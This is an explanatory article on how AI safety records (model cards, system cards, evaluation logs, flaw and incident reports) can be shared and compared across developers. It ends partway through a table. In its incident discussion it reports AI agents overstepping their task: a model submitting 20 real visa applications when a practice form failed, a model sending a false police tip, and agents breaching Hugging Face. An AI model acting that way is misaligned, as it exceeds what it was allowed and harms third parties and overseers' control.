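# Interoperability of AI safety records across developers

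## What interoperability means for AI safety records

AI safety records are documents and data that describe what an AI system can do, how it behaved in tests, what went wrong with it and which requests it refused. AI developers write many of them, and outside researchers, government agencies and the editors of public databases write others. Organisations often need records that someone else made. For example, a regulator wants to check a developer's test results, a developer needs to know about a weakness found in a competitor's model, and a social network has to recognise a picture that another company's software generated. Interoperability is the ability of one organisation to use another's records correctly without special arrangements, such as a private contract, a purpose-built program or a call to the author. The practical question is how much usefulness a record loses when it passes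 from its maker to the people who need it, and how much of that loss better formats could prevent.

### The records and the people who need them

Model documentation is the most familiar kind of safety record. A developer publishes a model card with a model to state its uses, limits and test results. Developers of leading models also publish a longer safety report at release, called a system card. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as a PDF on September 1. It is more than 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

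An evaluation result is a model's score on a test and the conditions of the test. It usually comes from an evaluation harness, software that runs a test on a model, scores the answers and writes a log. Suppose an outside laboratory gives a model 500 programming problems and the model solves 155 at the first attempt. The log then holds a score of 0.31, the model's name and, if the laboratory was careful, the settings of the run.

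A flaw is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows someone to violate a safety or security policy, whether or not it has led to harm. For example, a researcher might send a developer a flaw report that describes a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards and lists the steps to reproduce the problem.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, under some definitions, nearly caused it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August.

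Provenance metadata is information attached to a media file about how the file was made and with what tool. For example, an image generator can write its name and the date into every picture file. A watermark is a machine-detectable signal in the content itself, such as a faint pattern in the pixels.

There are also labels for harm and refusal. A harm taxonomy is a list of categories for sorting harmful content, requests or outcomes. A refusal is a model's or service's decision not to carry out a request, and also the signal that reports that decision. The signal often goes to another program. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), an earlier system card, reports that when a safeguard on the model blocks a request from another company's software, the reply by default gives a reason for the refusal with a structured category. The other company can then program its software to retry or switch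 to a different model.

| Kind of record | Who makes it | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | The model's developer | Companies that build on the model, regulators, outside testers |
| Evaluation results | Developers, outside testers, academic groups | Other developers, regulators, researchers who compare models |
| Flaw reports | Outside researchers, users | The model's developer, other developers whose models share the flaw, security coordinators |
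| Incident reports | Developers, operators, database editors | Regulators, other developers, insurers, courts |
| Provenance metadata and watermarks | Makers of generators and editing software | Platforms, newsrooms, viewers |
| Harm and refusal labels | Developers, moderation services | Software firms that build on the model, platforms, researchers |

The readers in the right-hand column want different things from a record. An evaluator who studies the visa applications wants the exact sequence of the model's actions so they can test for it elsewhere. An insurer wants to know which control failed and what the failure cost. A form that suits one may leave out information the other needs.

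### Common formats and schemas

A common format is a set of fields, allowed values and meanings that several organisations use for the same kind of record. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes one for American hospitals, called the Common Formats, which consists of shared definitions and report forms for patient safety events. The definitions matter as much as the forms. For example, they classify an event that reached the patient as an incident, whether or not it did harm, and one that did not reach the patient as a near miss.

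A schema is a machine-checkable description of a format's fields and allowed values. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for evaluation results. One field records the tester's relation to the model, with separate values for the model's own developer and an independent party. Before a file enters the shared collection, a program checks it against the schema for missing required fields, wrong data types and values outside the permitted list. The program cannot check whether the entries are true.

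### Three levels of interoperability

Lawmakers and standards bodies defined interoperability for other fields long before anyone needed the term for AI safety. *Sec. 4003. Interoperability* of the 21st Century Cures Act requires that American health software allow the exchange and use of information "without special effort on the part of the user". The European Commission's *Introduction to the European Interoperability Framework* defines interoperability for public services as the ability of organisations to interact towards mutually beneficial goals by sharing information and knowledge. Safety records call for both the limit on user effort in the American definition and the emphasis on organisations in the European one.

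In AI policy, interoperability can also refer to rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses "regulatory interoperability" to mean intentional overlap and consistency between rules, such as those of different countries. Without it, the same AI system may count as low risk in one jurisdiction and high risk in another (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). Consistent rules do not guarantee usable records, since two countries with identical laws can still receive logs that neither can open.

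The European Commission's *Interoperability layers* divides interoperability into four layers (legal, organisational, semantic and technical), while ISO/IEC 21823-1, an international standard for connected devices, has five "facets", according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Internet of Things (IoT)*. Three levels are enough for safety records: syntax, semantics, and organisation and law. The Commission puts the grammar of a message and its meaning in the same layer, but it is useful to separate them for safety records because readers can misunderstand a file that opens without trouble.

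At the level of syntax, interoperability means that the recipient's software can open the file and find its fields. This level fails when a regulator's database cannot import a score that exists only as a row in a PDF table. Wasi and colleagues observe that most existing AI "nutrition labels", short summaries of a system's properties modeled on food labels, are written for human readers and lack a standard schema. Syntax failures are visible because the import stops. They are also relatively easy to fix, either with a converter (software that changes a record's format) or with a language model that reads the table off the page.

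At the semantic level, interoperability means that "what is sent is what is understood", in the Commission's phrase. This level fails when a recipient who mostly runs toxicity tests, where low scores are good, mistakes the poor programming score of 0.31 for a good one. The mistake produces no error message, so it can pass into a comparison table unnoticed. Batzner and colleagues use this same pair of tests to explain why their schema has a field for whether higher or lower scores are better.

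Terminology causes the same trouble as numbers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers commonly use the first term and security professionals the second. A crosswalk, a table that maps one scheme's categories onto another's, can deal with this difference in terms.

"Incident" is harder because the word has several meanings. The State Department processed none of the 20 visa applications, so the affair may not count as an incident under a definition that requires harm. But Hoefer thinks it looks a lot like a "control incident" under US federal guidance of October 2026. That guidance covers significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not they affect anyone outside the developer. Public databases also differ in what they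 include. According to *RiskLens* (2026), the AI Incident Database collects near harms as well as realised ones, while the AIAAIC repository also includes controversies. An analyst converting a count from one definition to another needs details of each event that the record may not contain.

The organisational and legal level covers permission to share records and the procedures for sharing them. It fails when a developer learns of a flaw that also affects a competitor's model, but its lawyers cannot say whether antitrust law lets it share the report. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists liability exposure and contractual constraints as further barriers. Procedures can be missing even where the law allows sharing. Longpre and colleagues note that recipients of flaw reports do not share them with other groups by default, and that reporting forms set different terms for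 what the recipient may publish or pass on.

### Five steps and their arithmetic

A safety record is useful only if five steps succeed. Someone produces it, it reaches the recipient intact, the recipient reads it, the recipient interprets it correctly, and someone acts on it, for instance by repairing a model or changing a test. Incompatibility disrupts the middle three steps. Organisational and legal failures mostly stop a record from arriving, syntactic failures stop the recipient from reading it, and semantic failures cause the recipient to misinterpret it. Software can also stop a record from arriving, even when all permissions are in place. For example, a platform that strips the metadata from every uploaded picture removes any provenance record stored there.

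Production needs a strict definition so that it doesn't overlap with the other steps. A record counts as produced only if its content is sound and its owner is willing to release it. A report that a company prefers not to release has therefore failed at production, while one that the company wants to send but has no lawful channel for has failed at carriage.

Let p₁ to p₅ stand for the shares that pass each step. Every share is conditional, meaning that it counts only the records that passed the step before. The overall share that ends in action is then the product:

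S = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

This holds even if the steps depend on one another, because the conditional shares already account for that dependence. The following figures, invented for illustration, start from 1,000 events or facts that should be recorded.

| Step | Share that passes | Records left | Records left if the middle three steps are perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 0.9 | 900 | 900 |
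| Carried intact | 0.8 | 720 | 900 |
| Read | 0.5 | 360 | 900 |
| Interpreted correctly | 0.7 | 252 | 900 |
| Acted on | 0.5 | 126 | 450 |

The overall share is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.126. Perfect interoperability would raise it to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The difference, 0.324, is the loss from incompatibility, meaning the part of the records' value that is lost because the recipient cannot receive, read or interpret them. A further 0.55 is lost for other reasons.

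Advocates and sceptics of common formats can both cite this arithmetic correctly. Advocates can say that perfect formats multiply useful records by about 3.6, which is 1 divided by 0.28, the product of the middle three shares. That factor stays the same however low the outer two shares are. Suppose people produce only 0.3 of the records they should and act on only 0.2 of those they understand. Perfect formats then raise the overall share from 0.017 to 0.06, but sceptics can point out that 940 of the 1,000 events still lead to nothing.

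Repairing only one step helps less than repairing all three, for a related reason. In the table, perfect reading alone raises the overall share to 0.252, perfect interpretation alone to 0.18 and perfect carriage alone to about 0.158. These separate gains add up to roughly 0.21, well short of the 0.324 gain from repairing all three together, because a record that survives one step can still fail at the next.

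The model is crude in some respects. It gives every record the same value and counts a misread record as worth nothing, although a wrong reading can do harm. It also uses a fixed share for how many understood reports a team acts on, but a team that acts on 126 of 252 may not have the staff to act on 450 of 900. On the other hand, a larger body of reports can show which failures recur, which no single report can do, and the model does not count this gain.

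### Losses that a common format cannot repair

An empty database entry can mean that nobody made the record, that its owner withheld it, or that it failed to transfer. An outsider cannot tell from the entry which of these happened, so it is easy to blame the format. One way to check is to imagine that both organisations had the same software, the same vocabulary and a signed agreement to share. If a record would still be missing, incompatibility is not the reason.

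If a laboratory did not record the settings of a test run, no schema can recover them. A format can at most make the gap visible. The schema of Batzner and colleagues explicitly marks an unknown setting as absent instead of silently replacing it with a default value, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) treats unsupported fields about AI agents' failures in a similar way. Gaps in coverage are harder to see. NASA states that reports to its voluntary aviation reporting system cannot be used to determine the total frequency of events. Identical forms would not change that, because some people would still choose not to report.

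A safety record can be complete and correctly formatted even if the test behind it was invalid. If the test questions were in a model's training data, its score is a poor measure of its ability, and sharing that score in a common format only misleads more readers.

Late detection and unwillingness to publish also belong to the production step. Hoefer describes another case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it only in late September, and the police learned of it in early October, so most of the delay came before Anthropic had anything to report. Legal thresholds can also keep a report from being produced. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory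 reporting, though OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. A company may also hold back a candid report that it could easily send, for instance because a plaintiff could use it.

However, the production and interpretation of records are not entirely separate. CMS's *AHRQ Common Formats* (2013), a memorandum from the US agency that runs the Medicare health programme, names two interrelated obstacles to tracking harm in hospitals, which are differing definitions across reporting systems and underreporting of harmful events. It also cites government inspectors' view that much of the inconsistent reporting came from confusion about which events to report. Where that is so, a clear shared definition increases the number of records produced as well as the number understood, and the example's ceiling of 0.45 would rise.

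There is no such help for the last step. A developer can receive a flaw report, understand it completely and still leave the model unchanged. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that documentation does not reduce risk directly and that incident reports need clearer links to concrete measures.

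## Model cards, system cards and other model documentation

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release every trained model with a one- to two-page record called a model card. Its nine sections run from basic details and intended use through test data and results to ethical considerations and caveats. The cards were meant to help buyers and policymakers see how well a model works for different groups of people and compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. However, the sections are prompts for prose, such as "Out-of-scope use cases". The paper sets no units or allowed values, and it lets developers adapt the sections and withhold proprietary training details. As a result, two cards can follow the template and still have no entries that a reader can compare directly.

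Developers of leading models now publish much longer documents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, is about 60 pages long, and Anthropic's card of September 2026 is more than three times as long. These documents include tests of dangerous abilities and descriptions of safeguards, which the 2018 template lacks. A reader learns far more from them than from a two-page card, but both are PDFs, so the longer documents are no easier for a program to read.

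### Four formats and one invented model

Some documentation is partly machine-readable. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a guide from the company that runs the largest open repository of AI models, describes a card as a text file in two parts. A block of labelled values at the top lists the licence, languages, training datasets, parent model, task and sometimes test results. The website uses this block to filter and link models. The author describes intended uses, limitations and biases in free text below it. Visitors can therefore filter models by licence, but not by whether the developer warns against medical use.

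Two other formats come from software security, where companies list a program's components in a bill of materials so that they can find every product that contains a faulty one. The System Package Data Exchange specification (SPDX, 2024) has nine profiles, including one for AI. CycloneDX, a rival format from the security foundation OWASP, has a model card section in its machine-learning bill of materials.

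The EU's Model Documentation Form is part of the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Developers fill in the form as a document, keep it up to date, and give parts of it to regulators or to companies that build on the model.

The table shows how each format would record Tern-7B, a fictional language model with 7 billion parameters. Its maker adapted it from a parent model called Tern-Base and used 40 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity to train it. In tests, it solved 31% of a set of programming problems and performed poorly in languages other than English.

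| Fact about Tern-7B | Hugging Face metadata | SPDX 3.0 AI profile | CycloneDX | EU form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent is Tern-Base | `base_model` | Link between two packages | `pedigree.ancestors` | Model dependencies |
| Apache 2.0 licence | `license` | Two links, for the declared and the concluded licence | `licenses` | Licence |
| Generates text | `pipeline_tag`, from a list of tasks | `domain`, free text | `task`, free text | Output modalities, intended uses |
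| Learning method | None; free text below the block | `typeOfModel`, free text | `approach`, one of five values | Prose account of training |
| 7 billion parameters | No field to fill in | No dedicated field | No dedicated field | Total model size |
| Solves 31% of problems | `value`, a number such as 31.0 | `metric`, text such as "0.31" | `value`, text such as "31%" | No field |
| Poor outside English | None; free text below the block | `limitation`, free text | `technicalLimitations`, free text | No dedicated field |
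| 40 MWh for training | Carbon emissions in grams | Quantity and unit | Energy use by stage of the life cycle | Energy in MWh |
| Safety risk | No field | One of four levels | Named risks and remedies, free text | No field |

The parent model matches best, since all four formats can record it. The licence nearly matches, but SPDX separates the licence the author declares from the one the record's compiler concludes applies. SPDX's *AI*, the official definition of the profile, requires both. A Hugging Face card gives only the author's declaration, so a converter must either copy it into the second field or produce a record that breaks the profile's rules.

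The formats conflict in how they record the learning method. Most language models, presumably including Tern-7B, learn first by predicting text and later by reinforcement. CycloneDX lists "self-supervised" and "reinforcement-learning" as separate values but allows only one. According to the crosswalk *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, the "model type" on a Hugging Face card can be a learning method, a kind of machine learning or a modality such as text, so two authors may correctly enter "supervised" and "language model" for the same model.

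Scores also conflict, though less visibly. In the formats' own sample records, CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives an error rate as "3.2%", while the SPDX AI Working Group gives an accuracy measure as "0.4669192". Both formats store the value as text, so each would accept a percentage or a decimal. None of the four formats has the field that Batzner and colleagues added to their schema to show whether a higher score is better.

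Differences in energy reporting are harder to reconcile, because calculating energy use from carbon emissions requires knowing where the power came from, which the record may not include. Tern-7B's 40 MWh would cause about 16 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 2 tonnes on one that emits 50.

Some information has a dedicated field in only one format. Only the EU form has fields for the number of parameters and the amount of computation used in training. CycloneDX has a fairness assessment that names a group at risk and lists benefits, harms and remedies. SPDX has a field for the decision threshold used to compute a score, such as whether a spam filter acts at 50% or 90% confidence.

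A program that checks these records would miss the most serious gaps. The SPDX AI profile adds only two conditions, both about licences, and the CycloneDX model card section has no required fields. A record that omits Tern-7B's weakness outside English would pass both. Even a full record can be hard to search, because SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* field is a single string that may cover data sources, algorithms and test scores together.

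Changing the file type, by contrast, is already routine. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes a commercial product that exports the same model record as either CycloneDX or SPDX. The EU form may also get closer to the other formats, because slides from SPDX (2026) list readiness for the AI Act among the aims of version 3.1, which was still a test release in January 2026.

### Nearly twenty specifications

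There are many more formats than these four. In *Research on Metadata Standards for AI Models*, a paper for the Dublin Core community of metadata specialists, Qin and Jiang count nearly 20 specifications in use, though they call their statistics incomplete. The count includes specifications for documenting datasets, models and whole systems, so fewer than 20 serve any one purpose. They compared six in detail, from Google, the World Wide Web Consortium, IBM, Amazon, OpenAI and Hugging Face, and found different names for the same item, different hierarchies, and entries that combine several facts in a single passage of prose.

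Qin and Jiang looked up three families of models on six repositories and found less fragmented documentation for the popular ones. For Llama and DeepSeek, five of the six repositories had identical descriptive metadata, and only Kaggle used its own template. For Vicuna, which has fewer users, GitHub had an entry "Developed by" where Hugging Face had "Organizations developing the model", and the Chinese repository PaddlePaddle mostly had instructions for downloading and running it. Repositories apparently copy a well-known developer's card, so users see the same record even though the repositories share no standard. Three families are too few to show how widespread this is.

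### Documentation and downloads

In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested whether better-documented models are used more widely. They collected the model cards on Hugging Face as of December 22, 2025, and found that 753,881 of 2,305,649 models had no card. They compared the existing cards with draft documentation templates that a NIST consortium had circulated in September 2025.

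The researchers first compared headings, counting a card as a match if just one of its headings shared at least a quarter of its length with a heading in the template. Even with this lenient test, only 54% of the cards for the 39 most popular models matched the model template, compared with 35% of 92 cards for models with ordinary download numbers.

They then ranked models by how many of the template's words their cards contained, and compared that ranking with one by downloads. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.33 for the ordinary models and −0.04 for the most popular ones. They had used likes to help select the popular group, but did not use them in the correlations. A correlation of 0.33 is weak, as one ranking accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other (0.33² ≈ 0.11). In a third group of 16 models spread evenly over the download ranking, the correlation was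 0.31, but 16 models are too few to distinguish that from chance.

Word overlap is also a doubtful measure of quality. The two most frequent words in the Hugging Face cards were "information" and "needed", probably because the site's blank template marks each unanswered entry "More Information Needed". An unfilled template can therefore score fairly well. The study also reports that some template words, including "available", "number" and "benchmarks", never occur in the roughly 1.6 million cards, which suggests a counting error.

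Even a strong correlation between documentation quality and downloads would not show that documentation attracts users. A large company may have both the staff to write good cards and the reputation to draw downloads, and a popular model gains users who demand a better card. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards, provides better evidence from an intervention. It reports a moderate effect on downloads after detailed cards were added to 42 models with little or no documentation. But downloads are an odd measure of a safety record, because they don't count people who use the card as intended by reading a warning and rejecting the model.

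### AI Cards and Croissant

Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues (2024) designed AI Cards, a format for the documentation that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. An AI Card covers one use of a whole system and links to separate model cards for the components. Its visual summary has nine sections, including intended use, human involvement and risks. A machine-readable version holds the same kind of information as a network of linked statements, so an auditor's program could check, for instance, whether the developer has listed any measure against discrimination.

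There is little evidence that people would use AI Cards. The worked example is an illustrative product that watches students during online exams. The team surveyed 23 master's students, whose answers gave a usability score of 66.3 out of 100, slightly below the 68 that usability researchers usually treat as average. The team wrote that adoption would have to be assessed over time.

Croissant, a format for datasets that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, has spread much further. A Croissant file describes a dataset's files and fields precisely enough for software to load the data without custom code. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML generate these files automatically for datasets they host, and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required them for new datasets in its 2025 datasets track. Most authors get a Croissant file with almost no effort, which probably explains much of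 the difference in uptake. Automatic generation only covers what a platform can detect, such as file types and column names, so authors still have to write down how they collected the data and whom the data leave out.

### Risk levels in system cards

System cards often report a risk level, which each developer defines in its own safety framework. The table lists the lower biological-weapons thresholds in three developers' frameworks as of 2025.

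| Developer | Name of the level | What the name describes | Threshold, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | The model's ability | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| Anthropic | ASL-3 | A set of safeguards | Applies once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level, "uplift 1" | The model's ability | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

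No fixed rule converts one of these thresholds into another, even though they look similar. OpenAI measured a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's threshold depended on reference scenarios and the scale of harm. A model that gives novices real help with a weapon that can do only limited harm might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

Developers sometimes assign a label without confirming that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 before it had determined whether the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, also as a precaution. A database that stores only "ASL-3" or "High" does not show whether a model crossed the threshold or the company could not rule that out.

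The meaning of "High" has changed even within OpenAI. Under the company's first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could not release a model still rated High after safeguards. In the 2025 version, High describes the model's ability, and OpenAI may release such a model if the safeguards are good enough. In SPDX's safety field, which follows an EU product-safety regulation, "high" is the second-highest of four levels, below "serious". A recipient therefore needs the scheme's name and date along with the label, and preferably the test evidence behind the label.

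### The Hiroshima Process reports

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has tried to get comparable answers by asking all participating developers the same questions about how they apply the code of conduct from the G7's 2023 Hiroshima Process. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, participation is voluntary, and the questionnaire covers subjects such as risk identification, information security and content authentication. The OECD publishes the resulting reports and encourages yearly updates. It piloted the questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that pledged to join the first round, due in April 2025.

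Readers can put two companies' answers on the same subject side by side, which is difficult with two system cards that are structured differently. But the answers are mostly prose, and one question is about how the organisation defines and classifies risks, so each company can use its own risk levels within the common form. The OECD also does not certify the answers.

### Where documentation fails most

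If every model counts equally, documentation fails most often at production, the first of the five steps. A third of the models on Hugging Face have no card, and Bajcsy and Keyrouz found that about 1.52 million, or 66%, have no label for their task. *MetaGAI* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that the evaluation and limitations sections of existing cards are often missing or incomplete. A common format would not supply the missing information. These counts exaggerate the harm, because most of these models have hardly any users. When Bajcsy and Keyrouz took every 100,000th model in order of downloads, the top one had about 149 million downloads and the next sampled model with a card had 102 downloads.

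The pattern is different for leading developers' models, which matter more to regulators. These companies publish long system cards that anyone can download, and a language model can extract most of the tables. Interpretation is the weakest of the three steps that better formats could improve, because readers have no reliable way to relate one company's "High" to another's "ASL-3". Nobody appears to have measured how often readers get such comparisons wrong.

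## Evaluation results

Developers base risk levels such as "High" largely on test scores. People can easily copy a score from one document to another without the test conditions. Two organisations can then have different scores for the same model on the same test and be unable to tell why.

### From harness to published score

Suppose an outside laboratory runs a programming test on Tern-7B, the fictional model used earlier to compare documentation formats. The harness puts each of the 500 problems into a prompt template, perhaps after a few solved examples, and sends it to the model. The model generates its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time until it reaches a length limit or produces a stop sequence, a string that the harness treats as the end of an answer. The harness then extracts the program, runs it and marks it right or wrong. If 155 answers are correct, it logs a score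 of 0.31.

The log usually contains much more than the score. Inspect AI, a harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), saves the dataset, software versions, generation settings and a trace of each answer. Stanford's HELM saves similar information in up to five files. The lm-eval harness, from the research group EleutherAI, saves individual answers only if the user asks for them. The laboratory then publishes a table with the entry "Tern-7B, 31.0" and leaves out most of what the log contains.

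Many of the omitted settings could have changed the score. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its next token, and a tight length limit cuts off long solutions. The wording of the prompt and the number of solved examples in it also matter. The hosting company can affect the score too, because two companies may run the same model with different software.

Results for agents, which work through many steps with tools, also depend on the scaffold, the software that supplies the tools and instructions. Batzner and colleagues list scores on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. Claude Opus 4.5 scored far higher than the older Opus 4.1 with a scaffold called Claude Code (77.8% versus 42.2%), but lower with one called CORE-Agent (42.2% versus 51.1%).

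Safety test results can also depend on whether a model's safeguards were on. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports attacks by OpenAI's models on a simulated company network, with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. AISI warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in the public product. A database that recorded the score without this condition would mislead readers about what ordinary users can do.

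### Two scores for LLaMA 65B

The harness alone can change a model's score by almost 15 points. LLaMA 65B, which Meta released in 2023, scored 63.7 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU under HELM and 48.8 under lm-eval. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that researchers at Hugging Face noticed the discrepancy and needed a lengthy investigation to trace it to the harnesses.

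The two harnesses determined the model's answer differently. HELM had the model write an answer and checked whether it was the correct letter. The version of lm-eval then in use instead calculated the probability the model assigned to each complete option, letter and text together, and took the most probable option as the model's answer.

An invented question shows how these methods can give different results. Suppose the correct option is "B. An alloy of copper and tin" and a wrong one is "A. Gold". The model gives "B" a probability of 0.40 as the next token and "A" a probability of 0.30, so it answers correctly under HELM. The probability that it would continue with the option's exact text is 0.9 after "A" and 0.5 after "B". The complete options then have probabilities of 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27 for A and 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 for B, so lm-eval records A, the wrong answer.

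Both methods are defensible, but a reader who compares one model's HELM score with another's lm-eval score could misjudge the difference between the models by about 15 points. No formula converts one score into the other, because the gap depends on the model's probabilities for every question. If a record names the harness, readers can tell that the two scores shouldn't be compared. Getting a comparable score requires running the test again or recalculating the score from saved probabilities.

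### One loss, two perplexities

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower values are better. Engineers use it to check whether compression has damaged a model. Batzner and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B's perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, was 5.47 with one script and 8.79 with lm-eval.

Both numbers come from the same total loss. At each token of the text, the model has assigned some probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss for that token is −ln p. Adding these losses over the whole text gives a total, L. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, but the first script averages over tokens and lm-eval averages over words:

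Perplexity per token = e^(L / number of tokens)

Perplexity per word = e^(L / number of words)

Taking logarithms and dividing the second equation by the first removes L:

ln(perplexity per word) / ln(perplexity per token) = number of tokens / number of words

Llama-2-7B has a loss of 2.174 per word and 1.699 per token, so it splits the text into about 2.174 / 1.699 ≈ 1.28 tokens per word. A passage of 1,000 words would have about 1,280 tokens and a total loss of about 2,174. Dividing that loss by the number of tokens gives 1.70, and dividing it by the number of words gives 2.174. The perplexity is therefore about e^1.70 ≈ 5.47 per token and e^2.174 ≈ 8.79 per word.

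The number of tokens per word differs from model to model. OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, has perplexities of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word, which implies only 1.05 tokens per word. Its perplexity is about twice Llama-2-7B's per token but only 1.4 times per word. Llama-2-7B splits the text into smaller pieces, which are easier to predict on average, so per-token figures can mislead even when both laboratories use the same script.

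Anyone with the token and word counts can convert these figures exactly, unlike the MMLU scores. Even a "per word" label would prevent a false comparison. Batzner and colleagues' converter for lm-eval keeps the harness's name for each measure, so that a program does not average two kinds of perplexity together.

### The Every Eval Ever schema

Batzner and colleagues designed the Every Eval Ever schema to keep such conditions attached to a score. It has five blocks of information, shown here with the Tern-7B test and some invented settings.

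| Block | What it records | Entry for Tern-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, and whether the record comes from a run or a document | Independent laboratory; direct run |
| Model | Name, developer, and the hosting platform or local software | Tern-7B on the laboratory's own computers, with the software's version |
| Configuration | Temperature, length limit and stop sequences; for agents, also tools and limits | Temperature 0; at most 1,024 tokens |
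| Results | Measure, range, direction, score and uncertainty | 0.31 solved at first attempt; higher is better; standard error 0.021 |
| Individual answers (optional) | Each prompt, answer and mark, in a companion file | 500 rows |

A separate required field names the harness. The record also lists the test date separately from its own creation date, which matters when a contributor copies an old score from a paper. The companion file can include a digital fingerprint of each question and its reference answer, so an analyst can find the same question in two laboratories' files even if the laboratories numbered it differently.

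Few fields are required. A valid record needs a model, a source, a harness and a result, but can omit every generation setting and the date of the test. Batzner and colleagues chose this rule because a strict standard would have excluded many existing results. A record can therefore pass the automatic check and still be useless for comparison.

In May 2026, the collection held about 230,000 results, covering 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks and 31 reporting formats. These counts overstate the number of distinct models and benchmarks. The list of most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", and IBM Research notes that many of the benchmarks are variations on popular ones.

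Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning all these tests would cost between about $4,000 and $370,000. The low figure assumes a very cheap model and no second model to grade the answers, and the high figure assumes an expensive model with a grader. Neither includes the cost of agents or repeated runs. Reusing old results could save much of this money, but only where the records describe how the tests were done in enough detail, and the shares of completed fields show that most do not.

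| Field | Share filled, averaged over the 31 formats |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Web address or repository of the source | 96% |
| Identifier of the measure | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Hosting platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Length limit | 23% |
| Number of parameters | 3% |
| Licence | 3% |

These averages give a format with 50 results as much weight as one with 100,000. The hosting platform is missing or unknown in more than 98% of individual results, but 71% of those results come from one source, the research-paper site alphaXiv, which therefore dominates any count by result. IBM Research's article says that model providers named the platform 2% of the time and the temperature less than 25% of the time, but the first figure counts results and the second averages over formats. When both are averaged over formats, the shares are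 27% for platform and 23% for temperature, so the large difference disappears.

### Rerunning HELM

Batzner and colleagues also used the schema to check old results. They ran three open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 of HELM's benchmarks, converted HELM's official logs and their own into the common format, and compared the scores question by question. They could match the questions for 39 of the 42 model-benchmark pairs, and the scores largely agreed in most of those.

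The three failures came from a test of whether two product listings describe the same item. Both sets of records had 1,000 questions with identical numbering, but not one question was the same. A newer version of a data-handling library had changed the order of the rows from which HELM drew its sample. An analyst who matched the questions by number would have compared answers to different questions without warning. The questions' fingerprints revealed the mismatch.

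HELM's official record gives Pythia a score of zero on a reasoning test, with every answer empty. Lower-level files show that the model did write answers, but each began with a line break, which HELM treated as a stop sequence, so it cut the answers down to nothing. The new run, on different serving software, produced answers that were not empty, and some were correct. The common format made the empty answers easy to see, but the team had to search HELM's files and code to find the cause.

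On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the marks agreed for all three models. The test uses a high temperature, so some disagreement is unavoidable. If a model has probability p of getting a question right on any one run, two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². With p = 0.04, that is about 92%. The formula is only approximate here, because the official files had one answer per question and the new ones had five. Still, two laboratories can disagree on about 8% of marks even when both have complete records and follow the same instructions.

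### The Evaluation Cards audit

In a larger audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the public record a reader could check in this way. It combined results from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the models and benchmarks, and gave each score a path that shows exactly what it measures. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 version, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The audit covers about 102,000 results, and its main findings have different denominators.

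| Finding | Share | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
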